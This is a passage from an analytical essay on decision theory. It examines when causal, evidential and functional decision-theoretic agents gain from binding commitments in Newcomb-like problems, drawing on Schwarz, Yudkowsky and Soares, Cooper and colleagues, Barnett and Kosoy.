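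In those cases it is unclear what "ex ante" refers to. If Omega explains the rules of counterfactual mugging only after the coin has landed tails, there was never a time when the agent knew the rules but not the result. An updateless agent then has to reason from a position it never occupied, in which it knows about the offer but not how the coin landed. If it ignores the offer as well, it has to consider every predictor it might have met, and some of them might punish the policy that Omega rewards. For example, if another predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega, paying is the better policy only if the agent is more than about twice as likely to meet Omega as to meet that predictor.

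Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such predictors as unfair because the predictors reward or punish an agent for what it would do in a different problem. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing decision theories, since a predictor could be designed to punish the followers of any theory. Excluding them is less helpful to an agent choosing a policy in advance, which may meet unfair predictors too.

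## Whether a committed agent can be made to want a change

An agent that has committed may later want to undo the commitment, either because the predictor has already read the agent's policy or because the agent now expects to meet a different predictor.

### Buying a way out

Suppose an agent has signed the contract with the $2,000 fine for two-boxing. The predictor has made its forecast, the opaque box is full, and the signing fee is already spent. The agent gets $1,000,000 if it keeps the contract and $999,000 if it breaks it, which is $1,001,000 less the fine. Without the contract, it could take both boxes and keep the full $1,001,000. A causal agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to be released.

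The other party to the contract has a reason to sell the agent a release. The agent will take one box while the contract is in force, so the other party won't collect a fine and would gain from selling at any price. At $500, each side ends up $500 better off than if the contract stayed in force.

An evidential agent would also pay up to $1,000 to be released from its commitment if signing alone fixed the forecast. The box would then be certain to be full for everyone who signed, so taking both boxes would no longer be evidence that it was empty.

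Suppose instead that the predictor reads the agent's whole policy, including what it would do if someone offered to release it. A causal agent would accept the offer and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent has paid its signing fee for nothing. To put a figure on the loss, let the predictor be infallible, let an offer of release at price k (less than $1,000) come with probability r, and let the predictor foresee whether it will come. A causal agent that expects $1,000 without a contract should value the contract, before the fee, at

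999,000(1 − r) − kr.

If nobody can offer to release the agent from the contract, the contract is worth $999,000. A 10% chance of an offer to release it for $500 lowers that value to $899,050, so the agent should pay up to $99,950 extra for a contract that nobody can cancel. The agent needs a counterparty that will not sell a release, or a mechanism that neither of them can alter. A high release price in the contract isn't enough, because the other party could agree to waive it.

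An evidential agent doesn't want to be released from the contract if its choice is still evidence about the forecast. It would gain nothing even from free release, since it would one-box anyway. It would want release only if it had seen that the box was full, or if it knew its own policy so well that its choice gave it no further evidence about the forecast.

The post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* discusses program equilibrium, a notion from game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Such players can cooperate, but only because nobody can change a program after submitting it. If a player could rewrite its program after the opponent had read it, the player would again be tempted to defect.

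A commenter replies that agents able to modify their own source code do have the power to commit. But an agent that can rewrite itself once may be able to do it again. Whether it would want to depends on what the first rewrite changed. If that rewrite only blocked two-boxing and left the agent reasoning by CDT, the agent will want to remove the block as soon as the predictor has read its code. If the rewrite replaced CDT, the agent will judge any further change by its new theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT), has received a blackmail letter and could switch to CDT just long enough to pay. The agent declines because it reasons that agents willing to switch get blackmailed more often.

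### The central bank's problem

*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* argues that economists have understood the puzzle since the 1970s. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed a central bank that wants low inflation but also wants to raise employment. Workers and employers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If they expect little and the bank then lets prices rise, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. But if they foresee this, they expect high inflation and agree on higher wages, so the bank gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

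| | Public expects low inflation | Public expects high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps inflation low | Second best (like $1,000,000) | Worst (like $0) |
| Bank lets prices rise | Best (like $1,001,000) | Third best (like $1,000) |

The post credits Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter with noticing in 1982 that the bank's problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the public as the predictor. Whatever the public expects, the bank does better by letting prices rise, yet it would do better still if it could commit to low inflation beforehand. The post concludes that whether to take one box or two depends on when the agent is choosing. The agent should commit to one box if it is choosing beforehand, but take both if it is already in front of the boxes.

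The legislature that sets a bank's mandate can usually release the bank by changing it, and once wages are fixed, both may see an advantage in making an exception. Even a strict mandate won't lower wage-setters' expectations of inflation if they expect exceptions, so it must also be hard to suspend.

Monetary policy has a counterpart to Son of CDT, the theory that a causal agent would adopt for the future while still two-boxing for predictors that have already read its policy. A central bank that starts planning today can treat today's expectations as fixed, so its best plan is to inflate once and then keep prices stable. The economist Michael Woodford's "timeless perspective" rules this out by having the bank follow the rule it would have chosen long ago. The post calls this a sensible way to set up the problem, not a new decision theory. But a bank that follows the rule gives up the gain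 from inflating once, which CDT would have it take, so the rule doesn't come from CDT.

The post's "standard theory" is in effect CDT, because it assumes that an agent in front of the boxes should treat their contents as fixed. An evidential agent facing an opaque box has no such inconsistency, since it favours one-boxing both beforehand and at the time. A commenter similarly argues that any flaw lies in how CDT models causes, not in maximising expected utility itself. The economic comparison therefore explains why a causal agent wants to be bound and later wants release, but it can't show that two-boxing is right. Weber (2016) also compares Newcomb's problem to a commitment problem, but in his analysis the choice in front of the boxes depends on the agent. A risk-neutral agent takes one box if its confidence in the predictor, expressed as a probability about the order of moves, is above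 a threshold.

### Newcomb's Revenge

The macroeconomist advises committing to one-boxing now, in case someone with a prediction machine ever appears. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has also endorsed binding oneself in advance to one-box. The argument is that one-boxers do better in Newcomb problems and that the disposition makes no difference anywhere else. Schwarz denies that it makes no difference elsewhere. In his counterexample, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

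With infallible predictors, the four possible policies pay as follows.

| In Newcomb's problem | In Newcomb's Revenge | Payoff from Newcomb's predictor | Payoff from the demon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

What the agent does in Revenge has no bearing on the demon's forecast, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes there. That leaves the question of what to be disposed to do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent will face exactly one of the two problems, and let q be the chance that it is Newcomb's. The two dispositions are worth

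one-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

two-boxing: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q).

One-boxing is ahead by 1,999,000q − 1,000,000, which is positive only if q is greater than 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. This threshold barely changes if both predictors err 1% of the time. It falls to about 17% if Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time and the demon only 60%, so an agent should care much more about which predictor is more accurate than about the extra $1,000.

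The next table shows how much each kind of agent would pay to bind itself to the choice it would not otherwise make in Newcomb's problem. The amounts hold if the predictors are infallible and the agent binds itself before either predictor examines it.

| Chance of meeting Newcomb's predictor | Evidential agent, to be bound to two-box | Causal agent, to be bound to one-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
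| 25% | $500,250 | $0 |
| 50% | $500 | $0 |
| 75% | $0 | $499,250 |
| 100% | $0 | $999,000 |

If the demon is certain to come, the evidential agent, and not the causal agent as is usual, gains by binding itself. It commits to two-boxing in a problem it will never face, while the causal agent does not need to change.

Suppose a causal agent has followed the macroeconomist's advice and then learns that the demon is coming. It should pay up to $1,000,000 to be released from its commitment before the demon examines it, and nothing afterwards. With Newcomb's predictor, release would cost the agent $999,000 before the examination but gain it $1,000 afterwards.

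### Is the demon unfair?

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered almost the same case, a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They concede that FDT loses there and say that no decision theory is safe from such problems. They invent "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet and would make its followers rich if a predictor rewarded them for following it. Their claim for FDT covers only "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to which boxes the agent will take, however it decides.

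Schwarz replies that the two cases look completely analogous, since each demon in effect gives a million to those it believes to have a certain disposition. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, he adds that there is no neutral test of fairness by which FDT always comes out ahead. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential decision theorist can read "depends" as a matter of evidence, and then EDT will often do better than FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of fairness needs work. Someone might keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT agent can never escape it, while other agents might.

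Unlike in Newcomb's problem, no choice made in Revenge is evidence about the forecast. Every theory discussed here therefore recommends taking both boxes, and the case can't show that any of them chooses badly once the demon has arrived. Schwarz uses it to ask which disposition to acquire beforehand, and for that purpose a million dollars is worth the same whether it comes from an unfair demon or a fair predictor. Calling the demon unfair may defend FDT as a theory of choice, but it doesn't defend the advice to bind oneself to one-boxing without knowing which predictors exist.

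*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT, objects more specifically that Revenge works only by deception. Suppose the demon makes its forecast by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that it faces Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows which simulations exist, the simulated agent will suspect that the demon is running it and choose both boxes. The demon then fills the real box, and the agent collects $1,001,000. FDT loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes that Newcomb's predictor is running it.

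If deception is allowed, the post continues, there is also "Newcomb's Apology", in which the demon fills the box for agents whose simulations one-box in Newcomb's problem. The real agent can then take both boxes without affecting the forecast, so the payoffs are those of Revenge with the dispositions swapped. Let n, r and a be the chances of meeting Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. A one-boxing disposition is the better one if

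999,000n + 1,000,000a > 1,000,000r.

If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out, and any chance of meeting Newcomb's problem favours one-boxing. But the post's only reason for thinking them equally likely is that their stories mirror each other, which is weak evidence about how often either would happen. A demon could also avoid deceiving anyone by reading the agent's diary, or a blog post in which the agent promises to one-box, instead of running simulations.

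Another example in the comments combines two problems, "Mini Newcomb" and "Bloody Revenge". The boxes are worth $1 and $1,000 in Mini Newcomb, and $1,000,000 and $1,000,000,000 in Bloody Revenge, where the demon looks at what the agent does in Mini Newcomb. With these sums, an FDT agent will two-box in Mini Newcomb if it gives Bloody Revenge a chance of about one in a million or more. The commenter concludes that no such problem has an answer by itself and that a decision theory needs a list of the problems the agent might face, with a weight for each. This conclusion concedes most of what Schwarz needs, since he holds that nobody can say which disposition is better without more information about the world.

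### Demons and employers

That information may be easy to get. The reader who told Schwarz that vengeful demons are rare cited a 2014 essay by Nate Soares, which claims that Newcomb-like problems are the norm. People constantly judge character to decide whom to hire, confide in or lend to, and someone who can be relied on not to take advantage gets the larger reward but gives up a small extra gain. If such cases count as Newcomb problems, the chance of meeting Newcomb's predictor is far above 50.03%.

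Schwarz answers that they look like Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing but money, pleasure or time in prison. Real people care about one another, their integrity and their reputation, and they like to punish unfair offers. For someone like that, as for a hitchhiker who minds breaking a promise, repaying trust is the best act. His earlier post illustrates this with twins awaiting trial. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin who minds her sister's years as much as her own has no reason to confess. Confessing adds eight years to their combined sentence if her sister stays silent and makes no difference to it if her sister confesses. Schwarz would therefore build a causal agent that cares what happens to others if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world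 like ours. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. *Against Newcomb* (2025) goes further and argues that Newcomb's problem could never occur on the best way of making it a real decision, which the philosopher Terry Horgan proposed.

The reply depends on what the agent wants. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better in our world if they followed FDT, so the reader's point stands for them. But that point supports a commitment to repay trust, which is different from a commitment to one-box. An employer wants to know whether a candidate will steal, and many honest people would take both boxes from a machine. A firm looking for a hard bargainer may instead prefer someone who never passes up money, which is a small-scale version of Revenge without the demon.

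Another reader asked whether an agent could bind itself separately for each problem, to one-box in Newcomb's problem and two-box in Revenge. Schwarz agrees that everyone would two-box in Revenge, but this doesn't help, because the demon and Newcomb's predictor both look only at what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. No set of separate commitments can therefore satisfy both. The agent could satisfy both only by changing its commitment between the two readings. If it were due to meet the demon on Monday and Newcomb's predictor on Tuesday, it might be bound to two-box in Newcomb's problem until Monday evening and then bind itself to one-box. This works if the demon asks what the agent would do in a Newcomb problem that day, but fails if the demon asks about Tuesday, because it will foresee the change.

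### Does a bound agent decide anything?

Schwarz's bound agent is an automaton with nothing left to decide. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that people can bind themselves this way. The commenter argues that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide then whether to wash them, and that the resolution will only be a recommendation from a past self.

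*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* is more hopeful. It proposes a "great commitment" to do, in any situation, whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and holds that people can make this commitment by changing how they think about acting correctly. Telling oneself to get up early, for example, often works. The post describes this as loyalty to one's past self and accepts that the commitment forces the later self to be irrational.

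It tests the idea on a version of William MacAskill's Bomb. An agent alone in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left-hand box holds a live bomb. Omega, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, would have kept the left-hand box empty if it had predicted that the agent would take that box even on seeing a bomb in it. In advance, an agent might well accept such a small risk of burning to death to save hours of cleaning. In the story, the agent accepted that risk and Omega made its rare mistake. The agent weeps, repeats the calculation, reaches for the right-hand box and finds that it can't take it. More than an hour later, it takes the left-hand box and dies.

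This agent thinks more than an automaton would, but mostly about what the great commitment requires, because the commitment doesn't list the cases it covers. Schwarz could accept this and still say that the agent never decides whether to comply. He also allows for an agent that goes beyond blind execution and deliberately chooses acts by asking whether agents who do well are disposed to perform them. He names FDT among the theories that result. Such an agent does decide when it faces the boxes, but no longer by CDT or EDT.

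Part of the dispute is about the word "rational", and settling it would not change anyone's winnings. One commenter on the commitment-theory post would not concede that anyone should make a later self irrational until a better account of rationality, on which an agent should always do what is rational, had been ruled out. According to *pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory*, a rational policy can include irrational decisions without contradiction, because the word describes the policy in one case and the decisions in the other.

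A predictor's forecast may well depend on how the agent is bound. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an attack on FDT, describes a predictor with 99.9% accuracy that finds everyone asleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. An agent held only by a contract would have thirty years to look for a way out, and a predictor that takes this into account will probably leave it asleep. The same is true of an agent locked into a mechanism that someone else could open, because the agent will still want to be let out. An agent that has really changed its standard of choice would refuse release, so the predictor doesn't need to consider whether anyone will offer it.

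## How a causal agent can respond without binding itself

A causal agent with its own reasons to take one box would need no contract, and an offer of release would not tempt it. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, a causal agent's values are the same whether it evaluates a single act or its whole policy, so evaluating the policy does not give it such reasons, even though the predictor reads the policy.

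### Why planning a whole policy doesn't help

Let h be the history so far, π a plan for all the acts to come, a the next act in the plan, and e what the agent observes next. Proposition 7 in Everitt and colleagues' paper states that

P(e | h, do(π)) = P(e | h, do(a)).

The proof splits the left-hand side by the hidden state s, which in Newcomb's problem is whether the opaque box is full. Intervening on the acts removes every factor that gives the probability of an act in state s. What remains is the probability of each state given the history, P(s | h), and the probabilities of the observations. Under any plan, the probabilities of the observations that might follow e add up to 1, so they drop out. That leaves

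Σₛ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a),

which contains the next act and nothing else from the plan.

An evidential agent keeps the factors that intervention removes, so planning to one-box raises its probability that the box is full. For a causal agent, that probability stays at P(s | h) whatever it plans, because no act in the model causes the hidden state. The contract with the $2,000 fine helps a causal agent because signing comes before the forecast and can influence it, whereas a plan to one-box concerns only acts that come after the forecast.

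CDT's values also depend on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can rewrite any such model with a single hidden state and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance that operates after the act. The probabilities of acts and observations stay the same, and so do the evidential values, but the causal values change to match those of act-based EDT, which favour one-boxing. The rewritten model misdescribes Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. But it shows that a causal agent would one-box if it had good reason to think its choice causally preceded the forecast.

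### The agent as the predictor's simulation

Suppose the predictor works by running an exact simulation of the agent, and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the simulation takes only that box. The simulation has the agent's memories and sees the same two boxes, so an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real chooser. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is real.

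Cooper and colleagues, who cite earlier versions of the argument by Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and Jessica Taylor, work out the result for an agent that thinks the two possibilities equally likely. By one-boxing, it gains on average

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

This calculation is causal because the agent never treats its act as evidence about an already filled box. One-boxing is the better choice whenever the agent's chance of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, so the agent doesn't need to think that it is likely to be the simulation.

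An agent that reasons this way will one-box without a binding commitment. Like an evidential agent, it therefore gains nothing from making one if the predictor's simulation is exact, and it would refuse the $300,000 contract.

The argument assumes that the agent, even if it is a simulation, cares how much money the real chooser receives. An agent that wanted money only for itself might take the extra $1,000, reasoning that if it is a simulation, it will never spend the million. The argument also requires a predictor that might plausibly run simulations, so it doesn't apply if a great-grandfather filled the boxes eighty years ago based on what he knew of his family.

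Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the forecast even so. They propose that whether an agent should think it might be something depends only on how that thing behaves. If a forecast is sure to match the agent's act, the agent should treat it as an exact copy. This extends the argument to every accurate predictor, but it is harder to believe, because it is much less clear what it would mean to wonder whether one is a great-grandfather's guess than to wonder whether one is living in a simulation.

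Under the proposal, the agent must also disregard differences it can see. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down knows which twin she is, and a causal twin who relies on that knowledge will defect. CDT favours cooperation only if she gives some credence to being the other twin despite the shoes.

### Halfing and thirding

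With a less accurate predictor, the agent also has to judge how likely a simulation is. Cooper and colleagues model their 75%-accurate predictor with a coin toss. On heads, the predictor ignores the agent and fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The box is therefore full three times in four for a one-boxer and once in four for a two-boxer.

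One chooser faces the boxes if the coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure: a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and she never remembers any other waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes, and the same two answers are available here.

According to "halfing", the agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, because it would face them either way. It gives tails a probability of 1/2 and divides that equally between being the simulation and being real, so its chance of being the simulation is 1/4. According to "thirding", the agent should count choosers. On average there are one real chooser and 0.5 simulated ones, so the chance of being the simulation is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

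| | Chance of being the simulation | Gain from one-boxing | Gain times 1.5 choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | $373,875 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $499,000 |

Judged ex ante, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. Thirding gives exactly the same difference when the gain per chooser is multiplied by the expected number of choosers. This is because thirding weights each situation by how often it is expected to arise, and CDT then adds up what the act would cause in each.

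Both rules favour one-boxing here, but they disagree if the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. Ex ante, one-boxing is still worth $750,000, while two-boxing is worth $650,000. An agent that follows thirding expects to gain about $66,667 by one-boxing, which multiplied by 1.5 gives the ex ante difference of $100,000. An agent that follows halfing expects one-boxing to lose it $50,000, so it takes both boxes. A causal agent that uses halfing would therefore still pay up to $100,000 to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor tosses the coin.

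### Which predictors simulations can imitate

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if an agent's choice is linked to the rest of the world only through exact copies of the agent, CDT with thirding always permits the ex ante best policy. CDT permits a policy if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no better act. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the result extends to other dependence functions, the rules that turn an agent's mixing probabilities into a forecast or another person's policy.

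Simulations can reproduce a dependence function if and only if some predictor could follow it by sampling a fixed number of the agent's acts and responding to them. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible when the function can be written as a polynomial in the act probabilities with no negative coefficients. The 75%-accurate predictor meets this condition because it fills the box with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing.

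A predictor that works from N sampled acts cannot fill the box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Under that rule, the box is never filled for someone certain to take both boxes and always filled for someone who tosses a fair coin. To never fill it for the certain two-boxer, the predictor must leave it empty whenever all N acts are two-boxing. A fair coin produces such a run with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the coin-tosser's box would sometimes be empty.

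If the dependence function is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The imagined predictor samples many acts and responds to their frequencies as if they were the agent's probabilities, so three one-boxing acts out of four count as p = 0.75. As the number of sampled acts grows, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one, and CDT with thirding permits the best policies in each approximate problem. But a badly chosen sequence of approximations can contain small wiggles that make CDT permit almost any policy in the approximate problems.

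If the function is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, the agent does not need a sequence. It only considers how the forecast would change if the policy it expects to follow changed slightly, and a few imagined simulations can capture that response. Cooper and colleagues also offer a version without simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding. In this version, the agent's credence that it is a given dependant is proportional to how often that dependant is expected to act, multiplied by a weight for how strongly the dependant's policy responds to the agent's.

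These weights aren't unique. If the predictor ran a second simulation and ignored it, the agent's chance of being real would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, but it would choose the same way. One can fairly object that an agent's beliefs about where it is should depend on evidence, whereas these are chosen to make the best policy permissible. Cooper and colleagues openly aim to find beliefs that would justify good policies.

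### When CDT permits a bad policy too

Under each of the exact methods, CDT permits a policy if and only if the slope of the ex ante payoff at that policy is zero or negative in the direction of every act. The best policy always passes this test, but others can too. CDT may permit even the worst policy, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip.

Take a predictor that runs two independent simulations and fills the box only if both take one box. There are three choosers, so by thirding the agent has a 2/3 chance of being one of the simulations. If it is, its choice matters only when the other simulation one-boxes, which happens with probability p. The causal gain from one-boxing is then

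2/3 × p × 1,000,000 − 1/3 × 1,000.

| Chance of one-boxing the agent expects of itself | Causal gain from one-boxing | Ex ante value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$333 | $1,000 |
| 0.0005 | $0 | $999.75 |
| 1 | $666,333 | $1,000,000 |

CDT permits all three policies. An agent that expects to take both boxes assumes that the other simulation will cause an unfavorable forecast whatever it does itself, so it has no reason to take only one. It gets only $1,000 and would pay up to $999,000 to bind itself before the predictor runs the simulations. Even though it might be a simulation, this causal agent needs a commitment unless it already expects to one-box.

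Cooper and colleagues' bank robbers are in a similar position. In the version where Theodora samples three of Dorothea's acts on each of two awakenings, Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations. CDT permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy. It also permits her always to defect, since a single cooperative simulation can't change a majority of three. And it permits the worst policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, because a small change in either direction from there would make no difference to first order.

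### Poisoned wine

If the forecast can change discontinuously with the agent's policy, CDT may not permit the best policy. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining 0, and drinking poison −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. If it is the demon's simulation, its act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink regardless of what is in the bottle. If it is the real agent, the wine is good and drinking would gain it 1. It therefore prefers to drink, but once it assigns any probability to drinking, it expects poison and prefers to abstain. A binding commitment never to drink would end this wavering, so the agent has reason to want one.

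Cooper and colleagues prove that no change in self-locating beliefs can solve this case if the beliefs meet two conditions. First, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and thinks that its act makes the copy's matching act more likely. Second, it gives no credence to situations that its policy rules out. An agent could abstain because it fears poison, but if its own policy guarantees that there is no poison, that fear violates the second condition.

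The method also fails if the simulation and the real agent can't randomise independently. In another of their examples, the agent may pay $1 for either of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box its simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. When the two can toss separate coins, the agent should pick a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. When their choices must match, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But an agent that expects to buy nothing also expects each box to have a 50% chance of holding the $3, so the real agent would rather buy one.

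### Simulations that see into the boxes

When both boxes are transparent, neither a causal nor an evidential agent leaves the $1,000 if it is certain that it is not a simulation. But a simulation may also see a full box, and what it sees is not evidence of what the real box contains. Cooper and colleagues apply the same test to each observation separately, which extends their results to agents that observe something before choosing. The right choice for a causal agent then depends on what the predictor shows its simulations.

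In one version of the problem, a perfect predictor runs one simulation of the agent, shows the simulation a full box, and fills the real box if the simulation leaves the $1,000. An agent that sees a full box and expects to one-box has an even chance of being the simulation. One-boxing raises the real agent's winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is real, so the average gain is $499,000.

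An agent that expects to take both boxes has an even stronger reason to change its mind. The predictor would never fill the real box for such an agent, so if the agent sees a full box, it must be the simulation. One-boxing would then cause the predictor to fill the real box and gain the real agent $1,000,000, so CDT permits only one-boxing.

If the predictor runs one simulation and shows it an empty box, an agent that sees a full box knows it is not the simulation and takes both boxes. If the agent sees an empty box, it should refuse the $1,000, because it may be the simulation, and refusing would then lead the predictor to fill the real box.

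A predictor might also run two simulations of the agent, one that sees a full box and one that sees an empty box, and fill the real box only if both leave the $1,000. An agent that expects to take both boxes in either situation has no reason to change one of those choices, because changing only one would not fill the box.

| What the simulations see | What CDT permits | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One sees a full box | One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 |
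| One sees an empty box | Both if full, one box if empty | $1,001,000 |
| One sees each, and both must one-box | One box always, or both boxes always | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |

With a single simulation, the causal agent sees the boxes and then adopts the policy it would have bound itself to. Unlike an updateless agent, it doesn't knowingly give up $1,000, because it isn't sure that the money in front of it is real.

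Counterfactual mugging works the same way if Omega simulates the agent only when the coin lands heads, and tells the simulation that it landed tails. An agent asked for $100 then has an even chance of being the simulation. Paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as the policy's expected value before the coin toss. If Omega instead predicts the answer without creating a simulation that has experiences, the causal agent knows that it is real and keeps its $100.

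### Choosing the policy itself

Another causal argument for one-boxing does not require the agent to be uncertain about where it is. Barnett describes Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 version in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Spohn adds the agent's decision to the causal diagram as a common cause of the act and the prediction. He then simplifies the diagram by replacing the decision with an arrow from the act to the prediction.

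Spohn denies that the new arrow represents backwards causation, although it looks that way. On his account, the arrow stands in for the decision, which came before both the act and the prediction. An agent that calculates with the simplified diagram treats the prediction as varying with its act, so it takes one box.

Barnett proposes a theory with the same motive, policy-based causal decision theory, and thinks that it may be equivalent to Spohn's. The causal diagram for Newcomb's problem contains a node for the agent's policy, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. Ordinary CDT intervenes on the act. Barnett's agent intervenes on the policy, and values an act a by

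Σₒ P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) · U(o),

where o ranges over outcomes and U(o) is the utility of each. Setting the policy changes the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

Proposition 7 doesn't rule this out, because Everitt and colleagues use "policy" differently from Barnett. For them, intervening on a policy means intervening on a series of acts that come after the hidden state. Barnett's policy is a fact about the agent that exists early enough for the predictor to read it.

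Because the dependence is still causal, the theory gives different answers where the predictor controls less. The agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because its policy causes neither the termites nor the lesion. Functional decision theory gives the same answers, but Barnett objects that it has the agent suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. That is a logical contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The causal theory has the agent suppose that it had a different policy, which is false but possible.

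### Does this change the theory or the problem?

The decision theorist James Joyce grants that a causal agent in front of the boxes may wish it had the options of a one-boxer, but denies that it has them. The policy the predictor read is now in the past, as are the contents of the box. Barnett answers that choosing to one-box is also choosing "to have been" the kind of agent that one-boxes. A causal decision theorist will find this hard to accept, since CDT judges acts by what they cause, and nothing the agent does now can affect what kind of agent it was.

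Barnett also considers the objection that the theory changes the problem. Everyone agrees that a causal agent with advance warning should make itself a one-boxer, but the critic says this is irrelevant once the agent is facing the boxes. Barnett replies that the theory still ranks the acts available in the original problem and changes only how it calculates their value. This answers the objection as stated, but it also means Barnett accepts that the theory has changed, because CDT holds fixed whatever the act can't influence, and Barnett's calculation doesn't.

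Another difficulty is deciding which parts of the past should vary with the policy. Barnett tests this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550, with a $100 discount for anyone who preregistered last year. The agent can't remember whether it did. If the chance that it did is p, signing up is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so it should sign up only if p is at least one half. The best policy was to preregister and then sign up. A theory on which agents should act on the best policy might therefore seem to imply that the agent should sign up whatever p is.

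Barnett avoids this by distinguishing policies only by the act the agent is now deciding on. Last year's preregistration then has probability p under either policy. The answer is sensible, but it comes from leaving out an arrow between the policy and a past act, while the diagram for Newcomb's problem includes one between the policy and a past prediction. The theory can't settle where the arrows go, because that depends on how the predictor works.

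Barnett's arrow from policy to prediction is easy to defend if the predictor simulated the agent or inspected its program. But the version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes also allows the psychologist to rely on a gene that predetermines the agent's choice. The gene then causes both the policy and the prediction, as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, and the policy doesn't cause the prediction. Intervening on the policy would not change the prediction, so a policy-based causal agent would take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

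## General conditions under which an agent never needs to commit

Under Barnett's theory, a causal agent has no need to commit when it faces some predictors, but not all. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, has proposed more general conditions under which an evidential or causal agent gains nothing by committing in advance.

### Precommitment games

Kosoy defines a precommitment game as a decision problem with added options to commit to a policy. In simplified notation, let Π be the set of policies available to an agent that doesn't commit, and B the set of available commitments. Each commitment b fixes one policy, g(b), from Π. An agent that commits has no further decisions to make, and each outcome it can then reach matches one with the same payoff that it could reach by following g(b) without committing. The $300,000 contract doesn't fit this definition, because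 an agent that doesn't commit never pays the fee or the fine.

A decision theory is stable in such a game if

Opt(Π ∪ B) ∩ Π ≠ ∅,

where Opt(Π ∪ B) is the set of policies the theory recommends when both sets are available. In other words, at least one recommended policy makes no commitment. The agent might accept a free commitment but would never pay for one.

Kosoy posted these results on an internet forum, without peer review or written-out proofs. She marked her original treatment of CDT as problematic and then replaced it. Her main results for EDT and CDT agree with simple examples, although the EDT result depends on how an evidential agent looks ahead.

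### The condition for EDT

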